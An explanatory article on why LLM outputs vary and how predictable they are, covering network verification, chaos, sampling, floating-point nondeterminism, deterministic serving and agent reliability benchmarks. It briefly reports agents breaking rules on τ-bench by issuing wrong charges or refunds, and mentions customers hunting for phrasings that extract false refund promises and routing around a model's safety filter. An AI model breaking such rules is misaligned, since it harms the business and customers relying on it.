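NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 300-neuron ReLU networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Tools have improved considerably since then, partly through an annual competition. Eight teams competed in 2025, on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

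Those problems are still a long way from an LLM. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters and classified photographs. LLMs are transformers, and the networks in the competition's transformer benchmark had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. For those networks, the verifiers checked whether changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 could change an image's label. The benchmark closest to a chatbot used small classifiers with 128 hidden neurons to sort sentences into two classes. A separate language model had turned the sentences into numbers, and the verifiers did not examine that model.

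Research on language transformers has similar limits. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, verified networks with one to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative but don't write text. Their proofs cover small changes to the numbers that represent a single word. For six-layer networks, their method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could.

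In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) verify text generation one prompt at a time, on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their program builds a tree of possible replies and always extends the most probable unfinished one. An automatic check labels each finished reply acceptable or not. If the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 62% and the unacceptable ones 8%, the other 30% is unresolved, so the chance of an acceptable reply is between 62% and 92%.

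The researchers called a prompt safe if that chance was at least 90%. Of 300 code-completion prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, they certified 25 as safe and 155 as risky, and could not settle the other 120. They capped replies at 32 tokens because the tree grows rapidly with length. The certificates are real guarantees about a large model, but an airline would need one for every question a customer might ask, as well as an automatic check that correctly recognises a bad promise.

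### Sensitivity and chaos

The logistic map repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, about 0.9943, and then about 0.0225. On average, each step doubles a small difference between two starting points. If they differ by 10⁻¹⁰, after 33 steps the difference is around 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.86, which is most of the range. Ten more correct digits at the start extend the forecast by only another 33 steps or so.

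Physicists measure the rate of this growth with the Lyapunov exponent, λ. Over t steps, a small difference grows roughly in proportion to e^(λt), and for this map λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. A system is chaotic if it has a positive exponent, stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle.

The logistic map has a shortcut. If x = sin²θ, the next value is sin²(2θ), so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). This formula gives the value at step 1,000 without computing the steps before it, but getting even one digit right requires about 300 correct digits of θ. In Rule 110, by contrast, every cell is exactly 0 or 1, so an observer can know the starting row perfectly, but there is no general shortcut for computing later rows.

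An engineer can also know an LLM's weights and prompt exactly. Sensitivity matters when something changes, such as a word in the prompt or the way the serving software rounds its sums. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made changes as small as rounding errors to the numbers representing a prompt and followed them through one forward pass of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most of these changes had no effect on the network's final internal state, but a few made it jump.

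A jump affects the text only if it changes which token the model picks. After "The capital of France is", one token normally has a clear lead, so the researchers adjusted the input until the top two were almost tied. They then tested a fine grid of inputs around that point, and the top token differed between neighbouring points 16% of the time. They suggest that this instability explains the failure rates of 23% to 31% that others had reported for teams of agents. That claim goes well beyond their evidence, since they ran no agents and generated no text.

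In *Chaos in reason* (2026), Jaca, Török and Benedek made small random changes to a prompt's numerical representation and measured how far apart the generated texts and internal states moved. The runs separated in irregular jumps but stayed within bounds, which the researchers regard as a sign of chaos. Jumps are to be expected, because two runs add identical text as long as they pick the same tokens, and once they pick different ones, their inputs differ by a whole word or more. Since the separation doesn't double steadily as it does in the logistic map, a single exponent may describe it poorly. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), published a few months later, still lists the exponent for generation as unmeasured.

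Strictly speaking, a model with limited input that always picks the top token isn't chaotic, because it must eventually repeat itself and chaotic systems never do. But the logistic map also eventually repeats itself when run on a laptop, which stores only a limited number of digits, so this objection to calling the model chaotic isn't very important.

The comparison fails more seriously because the distance between two texts or internal states isn't a reliable measure of how much their meanings differ. "Yes, you can have a full refund" and "We'll refund the whole fare" differ from the first word but give the customer the same answer, while "Your ticket is refundable" and "Your ticket is not refundable" differ by one word and give opposite answers. An engineer who wants to know how sensitive the assistant is should therefore compare its decisions.

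A model's internal state can be chaotic even when its text is regular. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes an artificial loop in which a small Qwen model received a blend of possible tokens at each step instead of a single chosen one. In one run of 2,000 steps, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle throughout, while the internal state was chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step. At that rate, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ between two internal states would grow to about 1 in roughly 250 steps.

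### Forecasting the average

Some properties of a chaotic system can still be forecast. If the starting point of the logistic map is known to only ten digits, nobody can predict the value of x at step 1,000. But for almost every starting point, the long-run share of steps on which x is below a is (2/π) arcsin √a, which is about 20% for a = 0.1. Similarly, meteorologists can't forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but they can forecast that July will be warmer than January and estimate its average rainfall. Developers can often use a network's size and the amount of training data to forecast its average error in predicting text, without knowing what it will write.

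Averages like these depend on the rule staying the same. If the 4 in the logistic map becomes 3.83, x soon settles into a cycle of three values, near 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, and the share of steps where x is below 0.1 falls from 20% to zero. A small update to a model could likewise greatly change an airline's measured error rate.

An average error rate also doesn't account for a customer who tries hundreds of phrasings until the assistant promises a refund. That customer is deliberately looking for exceptions, and the error rate for ordinary customers doesn't limit what such a search can find.

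## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

A customer trying to get an LLM to promise a refund by mistake may not need hundreds of phrasings, because the LLM can answer the same question differently each time. Part of this variation is deliberate, since the serving software normally picks each token partly at random. Some variation remains even when an engineer turns the randomness off, and most of that comes from rounding.

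### Sampling

The softmax function turns the network's raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum covers every possible token, and T is the temperature. Suppose the assistant has written "Your ticket is" and only three tokens can follow: "refundable" with a logit of 2, "not" with 1 and "transferable" with 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the middle row of this table:

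| Temperature | "refundable" | "not" | "transferable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects "refundable", one between 0.67 and 0.91 selects "not", and anything higher selects "transferable". Lower temperatures favour the leading token, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software instead takes the top-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

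Many services also offer top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens. The software keeps tokens in order from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, "refundable" and "not" together reach 0.91, so the software drops "transferable". After rescaling, the other two have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p protects well against absurd words, but here it slightly raises the chance of "not", which reverses the answer.

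Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the chance that sampling picks it every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 200 steps, it is about 13%. Setting top-p to 0.9 would remove this variation, because a token with a probability of 0.99 passes the threshold alone. Answers would then vary only at steps where no token has a probability of at least 0.9.

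### From rounding to a different word

The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Anthropic has told developers that results will not be fully deterministic at this setting.

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. LLMs commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. Adding 0.003 to 1 in BF16 gives 1, because 1.003 is closer to 1 than to 1.0078.

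This makes the order of addition important. Consider the sum of 1, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003. If a program adds from left to right, each 0.003 is lost to rounding and the total is 1. If it adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1 and 0.006, and their sum rounds to 1.0078. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

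An LLM adds long lists of numbers like this at every layer, and the order depends on how busy the server is. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation on the server's graphics processors (GPUs). They divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch, the group of customers' requests that the server is processing together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in its batch, the kernel splits it between two processors to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor can take whole rows, so the kernel computes a + b + c + d from left to right. With the numbers above, a quiet server would get 1.0078 and a busy one would get 1. Real kernels often keep extra digits while they add, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

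Batch size can also change which kernel the software uses. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several such choices, including how many pieces to split a long conversation into and how to combine results from several GPUs. It also notes that servers save work from earlier requests. If a customer repeats a question, the server may reuse part of the first calculation and compute only the rest, which groups the additions differently. The answer can therefore change even when nobody else is using the server.

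These discrepancies change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of a model that produced the same text up to a certain word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. A gap of 0.125 between two logits produces almost exactly the ratio of probabilities in the first run, and 0.125 is also the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. A single rounding step in one logit was therefore probably enough to change the word.

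From then on the two runs have different inputs, so the rest of the answer can go in another direction.

### Why threads are not the main cause

Horace He rejects a common explanation, which he quotes from Yuan and colleagues, that the GPU's parallelism makes the answers differ. According to this explanation, thousands of threads add their results to a shared total in the order they finish, and that order changes unpredictably from run to run.

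GPUs do have an operation that behaves like this, the atomic add. It guarantees that every addition happens, so none are lost, unlike in the race condition with the counter, but it doesn't guarantee the order. A kernel that uses atomic adds can therefore give different results for identical inputs. However, Thinking Machines Lab points out that the forward pass of an LLM usually contains no atomic adds. Where a kernel has to split a sum between processors, it can combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

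Two short tests support this. In the first, a GPU multiplied the same two large BF16 matrices 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit, despite the parallel threads. In the second, the GPU multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, once alone and once in a batch of 2,048 rows. The row's two results differed, but rerunning the test on the same equipment would reproduce both.

The server is deterministic from the operator's side, because the same set of requests, processed in the same groups, gives the same outputs. But a customer sees non-deterministic behaviour, because the answer also depends on other customers' requests, which the customer cannot see or control. Whether the server is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as an input. A developer who reruns a customer's prompt 1,000 times on an idle test machine may get the same harmless answer every time, and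 never see the one the customer got when the server was busy.

To measure the effect on a full-sized model, the lab then sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking for 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 went on to "Queens, New York" and eight to "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first split changed nothing important, but later splits produced the other variants.

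The lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This time all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, because the new kernels removed only the dependence on the batch and still ran in parallel and rounded their results.

Making a kernel batch-invariant makes it less adaptable. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide the work the same way for every batch. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder because the GPU has to split up a long conversation to process it quickly enough. Standard kernels choose the number of pieces that will keep the whole GPU busy, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250. The lab's version fixes the size of each piece instead, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into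 three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of what else the GPU is doing.

### How much do accuracy and length change?

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper by Yuan and colleagues accepted at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, measured how rounding affects test scores. The researchers ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Each model used greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes.

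They repeated this with three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 stores 7 binary digits of precision and FP16 stores 10. FP32 uses 32 bits and stores 23. The table shows standard deviations across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy is in percentage points, and length is in tokens per answer.

| Model | Accuracy: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
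|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The 9-point figure is less dramatic than it looks, because with 30 problems it is fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. The changes in length are more striking. Reasoning models write much more, so near-ties come up more often, and Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' two most likely tokens often had very similar probabilities. But part of the contrast comes from the test, which allowed the reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

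On the 500 problems, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32, but the average score barely changed. Running everything in FP32 doubles the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

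Extra precision makes it rare for rounding to change a token, even on another type of GPU, but doesn't rule it out. Batch-invariant kernels rule out differences due to the batch, but a new GPU or software version can still change the result.

Another option is to average over many sampled answers, which Yuan and colleagues recommend when enough compute is available. At a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation between set-ups on the 30 problems was up to 1.9 points with 16 attempts per problem and up to 0.9 with 64. They attribute most of this variation to rounding. That is doubtful, because random sampling alone would produce about as much variation with so few problems, and FP32 sometimes varied more than BF16 even though it rounds less.

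Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of server load. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models at temperature zero, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once, and changed nothing else. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution changed on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 problems, and its final answer on 16. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama, because the numbers of answers that became right and wrong were nearly equal.

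An airline that tracked only its average error rate would miss changes like these. They matter to the customers who got a different decision, and to a developer whose test compares one answer with a stored copy.

### The price of repeatability

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, one GPU running Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard version of vLLM, an open-source serving library, took 26 seconds. The lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds.

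Other developers quickly built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source serving library. The two faster versions of this mode had an average slowdown of 34%. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. LMSYS still recommended the new mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

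Slowdowns were larger in measurements from 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels increased the time for one round of token generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds with 32 requests in the batch. In November, Xin and colleagues reported that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them. Xin and colleagues also used larger models, with 30 and 70 billion parameters, across four GPUs, whereas the 2025 tests had used an 8-billion-parameter model on one.

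The same two teams found faster methods. Zhao and colleagues noticed that most standard kernels treat every position in a batch alike, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system, CoRun, processes each customer's prompt separately before generation starts, then fills empty places with dummy tokens to keep the batch size constant during generation. This reduced the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. Xin and colleagues kept the fast kernels but fixed in advance the few values that let the batch influence which kernel is used. Their system was only 8% to 11% slower than standard serving on average. Its speed depends on tuning those values for the expected traffic, and when they were tuned for the wrong kind, it sometimes took about four times as long.

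*LLM-42* (2026) takes a third approach, in which the server generates tokens at full speed, checks them with a fixed order of addition, and redoes any that don't match. An operator can't simply turn on batch-invariant kernels for the few customers who need them. The paper reports that a single such request forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels, which reduced throughput by 56%.

As of late 2026, neither library is deterministic by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta that may reduce performance, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists its mode as disabled by default. Xin and colleagues' results suggest that the slowdown need not remain a serious obstacle, but for now an airline that wants this guarantee has to request it and check what it covers. CoRun's guarantee, for example, holds only for the same weights, hardware and software, and the same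 division of the model between GPUs.

People who train models have the strongest reason to want consistent arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, serving software generates answers, and separate training software recalculates each token's probability before adjusting the weights. If the two programs round differently, the adjustments are based on slightly wrong probabilities. In a stress test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Xin and colleagues found that with standard software, the training reward reached 0.733 and then fell to 0.436. With identical arithmetic in both programs, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843.

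### Seeds and hosted services

Deterministic serving can reproduce answers at temperatures above zero if the software also uses the same seed, because it then draws the same random numbers and picks the same tokens. A developer can use several seeds to get varied answers and reproduce any of them later.

The same seed can still give different answers because it fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. In the refund example, the boundary between "refundable" and "not" was at about 0.6652. If rounding moves that boundary slightly and the random number falls between the old and new positions, the same seed selects a different word.

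Providers of hosted models therefore qualify their promises of reproducible output. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to developers who set a seed and keep all other parameters the same. Each response includes a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI changes its configuration. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says this may happen a few times a year. OpenAI also warns of a small chance that responses will differ even when the fingerprints match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same settings on Microsoft's cloud service, calls some variation "not uncommon". Cohere's *Predictable outputs* promises the same tokens for the same seed, but adds that model updates may invalidate the seed.

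Some controls are disappearing. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reported that OpenAI had marked the seed as deprecated in one programming interface and left it out of a newer one. Callers can't choose greedy decoding with Anthropic's recent models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* specifies that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset and that top-p must be at least 0.99. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit both settings for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. An airline that builds on such a model has to expect answers to vary when it designs its tests.

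### When the model or its inputs change

Answers can also differ for reasons other than sampling or server load. A provider may update the model or the software around it without changing the name customers use. New drivers and libraries can also alter the arithmetic, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. Occasionally the cause is a bug, as in 2025, when faulty code at Anthropic sometimes excluded the most probable token.

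Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token. Because the two experts have different weights, the output can change by much more than the rounding error. In some designs, each expert can process only a limited number of tokens from a batch, so one customer's text can displace another's from an expert.

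Number formats can also let one customer's request affect another's answer. Some servers use 8-bit numbers to save time and memory, and choose the rounding scale from the largest value in the batch. An unusually large value in one request then makes the rounding coarser for every request in the batch. Batch-invariant kernels can't fix this by themselves, because the scale is calculated from the batch and would vary even if the order of addition stayed the same. Xin and colleagues note that the fix requires either a separate scale for each token or a fixed scale.

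Requests can also be routed between models. A developer can have another model take over when Claude Fable 5.2's safety filters decline a request, and some products choose a model for every request, whether or not a filter has declined it. Anthropic warns that when a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to an older model, the older model continues without Fable 5.2's earlier reasoning. The customer may see only one assistant, even though two models with different information contributed to the answer.

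An agent's answer also depends on what the harness adds to the customer's prompt. A search may return new pages, a fare may have changed since the morning, or a slow database may time out. Outside services can change the tools they offer between requests. A model with perfectly repeatable arithmetic would still give a different answer in these cases, and often it should, since a customer whose flight has just been cancelled may now be entitled to a refund.

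To replay a disputed answer, an engineer needs the complete text the model received, including every tool result, along with the model version, settings and seed. If the server wasn't batch-invariant, even that record may not reproduce the answer. In that case, the saved output is the only reliable evidence of what the assistant told the customer.

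## Does repeatable output make a model predictable?

An airline that turns sampling off and uses batch-invariant kernels can make its assistant answer the same prompt in the same words every time. An engineer can then predict the answer to any prompt that somebody has already tried, but most customers will type something new, and repeatability alone doesn't let the engineer predict those answers.

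Suppose a customer service assistant gives the right answer to "Can I get a refund on a non-flexible ticket?" 1,000 times in a row. If it is deterministic, the last 999 runs add no information. None of the 1,000 runs shows how it will answer a customer who writes "ticket isn't flexible, can i still get my money back".

### What greedy decoding hides

In the earlier example, the network gave "refundable" a probability of 0.67 and "not" 0.24. Greedy decoding always picks "refundable" here, and would do the same if its probability were 0.99. A tester who sees only the text can't tell these cases apart, although a slight rewording of the prompt is much more likely to change the output in the first case than in the second. Sampling 100 continuations would reveal the difference, because in the first case about 24 would begin with "not".

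*Stochastic CHAOS* makes this its main argument against deterministic output. It reports that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when testers paraphrased or reordered the prompts, and that rare dangerous answers appeared only when testers sampled repeatedly. It adds that determinism makes exploits reliable. If a customer finds a phrasing that produces a false promise of a refund, for example, that phrasing will work every time.

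The paper separates three goals. Bitwise determinism means exactly the same output on every run. An engineer needs this to replay a complaint, and the paper accepts its value for debugging, audits and regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. Forecasting an error rate requires only distributional reproducibility, which means that outputs may differ but their frequencies stay the same. Customers mostly care about semantic stability, which means that the meaning stays the same even if the wording varies.

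However, most of the paper's criticisms apply to greedy decoding, not to deterministic serving. With deterministic serving, the airline can sample 100 varied answers to estimate how often the assistant gets a question wrong, and can reproduce any of them if it records the seeds.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures distinguish occasional from dependable success. For a given task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The chance that all eight fail is 0.1⁸, so pass@8 is almost 100%.

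Benchmarks average these figures over many tasks, and the result depends on how the failures are spread. Here are two imaginary assistants that each succeed on 90% of attempts:

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 90 tasks, always fails on 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Has a 90% chance on each of 100 tasks | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |

The first assistant is easier to manage because an engineer can find the ten bad tasks and send them to a person, whereas the second might fail on any task. With an average success rate of 90%, the lowest possible pass^8 is 43%, and pass^8 rises as the failures concentrate in fewer tasks.

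To estimate the measures, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what would happen if they picked k of those runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If five of six runs succeed, there are 15 ways to choose four runs. Five of those choices contain only successes, so pass^4 is 1/3. All 15 contain at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with incomplete instructions, gives an example with a larger gap, in which two successes in three runs give a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of zero.

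An agent's average score can stay steady between runs while many individual results change, as can also happen when server load changes. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks changed outcome, 15 in each direction. *ComponentBench* (2026) found more changes with a weaker model, GPT-5 mini, which controlled a computer by looking at the screen. It succeeded on 52.5% of tasks in both runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome.

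### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of this problem. The Princeton team tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. The other 26 tasks came from the airline section of τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

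Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The team then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions as a hurried user might type them, with abbreviations and typos. A program made 20% of tool calls fail, for example with timeouts or server errors. Another changed date formats and renamed data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

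The twelve measures fall into four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** compares accuracy under tool faults, format changes and paraphrases with accuracy under normal conditions.
- **Predictability** covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since an engineer might predict an agent's failures well even if the agent cannot.
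- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding too much, and how serious the violations are.

The overall score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to pass^k. A task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. If an agent handles a refund correctly in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. The score also equals 1 minus the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), divided by the largest possible variance, which is 0.25 and occurs when half the runs succeed. In this example the variance is 0.16, and 1 − 0.16/0.25 is 0.36.

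An earlier version of the paper miscalculated this. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula overestimated the variance, so every task with mixed results scored below zero and the software raised the score to zero. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
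| Corrected score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

### More accurate, slightly more reliable

The main finding held after the correction. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Part of the reason is that robustness makes up a third of the overall score and has almost no room to rise, since 12 of the 15 agents on the tracker already score at least 0.92 for it.

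Outcome consistency has more room to improve. The tracker's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, even though the team turned sampling off where it could. Rounding is one source of the remaining variation, but GAIA agents also browse a changing web, and another language model plays the customer in τ-bench. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) identifies ambiguous instructions and differences in the plans agents choose as other possible sources. Repeatable arithmetic would not remove all of this variation.

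Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Another explanation for some of this, which the researchers offer for hard tasks, is that an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with an accuracy of 50.3%.

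Outcome consistency isn't fully independent of accuracy, though the team intended it to be. Under the formula, an agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts can't score below 0.36 however its failures are spread, while one that succeeds on 50% can score zero. The four most accurate agents, at 74.6% to 80.0%, also have the four highest consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87.

Rewording tasks hurt the agents' performance more than breaking their tools did. Eight of the 15 agents have a perfect score for handling faults, but scores for handling paraphrases range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent that completes 75% of the original tasks and has a paraphrase score of 0.84 would complete only 63% of the reworded ones. Most recent models handled rewording well on τ-bench, where few sequences of actions are valid. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search. These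 scores may understate the problem because they compare averages, so the score doesn't change if a new wording fixes one task and breaks another.

The agents' confidence ratings have become better calibrated, especially those of Claude models. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. But an agent that is right on 80% of tasks could achieve this by reporting 80% every time, and an airline using it would not know which answers to check. The team also measured how often a successful run received a higher rating than a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent on the tracker scores only 0.54.

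Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

Agents can go wrong in many ways, so the inconsistency might disappear on simple questions without tools. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, word order or layout but require the same skill. Some variants have a different correct answer, so this is a slightly broader test than paraphrasing.

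The Google team ran each prompt six times and calculated "family pass^4", the chance that a model answers all four prompts correctly four times each. One mistake in the 16 answers counts as failure. The table shows the top five models and Claude Fable 5.2, which came ninth of 18.

| Model | One try | Same prompt, four tries | Whole family, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
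| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The top five averaged 85.8% on the last measure. All five had a 100% chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right, so there was no family they always got wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on a given prompt hardly varied. It had a 97.9% chance of at least one success in four tries and a 97.5% chance of succeeding all four times. Almost all its failures were on prompts that it got wrong every time, yet it could answer other prompts in the same families. A tester who saw the model repeatedly answer one version of a question correctly could therefore still be wrong about how it would do on the next version.

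Kelly and colleagues found that models that failed one prompt had only a weak tendency to fail the other three, whereas a missing skill should usually make a model fail all four. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures had been unrelated, its family score would have been 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had just one failed prompt, and different models often failed the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors. Something in that variant must be difficult, but people who checked it found nothing ambiguous.

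Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong, and about half from prompts with mixed results. Greedy decoding on a deterministic server would eliminate the mixed results, since each prompt would either always succeed or always fail. But some of the previously mixed prompts would always fail, and the tester would still have to try every wording to find them.

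Giving models more time to reason helped mainly with text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort on mathematical and rule-following task families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision families. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers.

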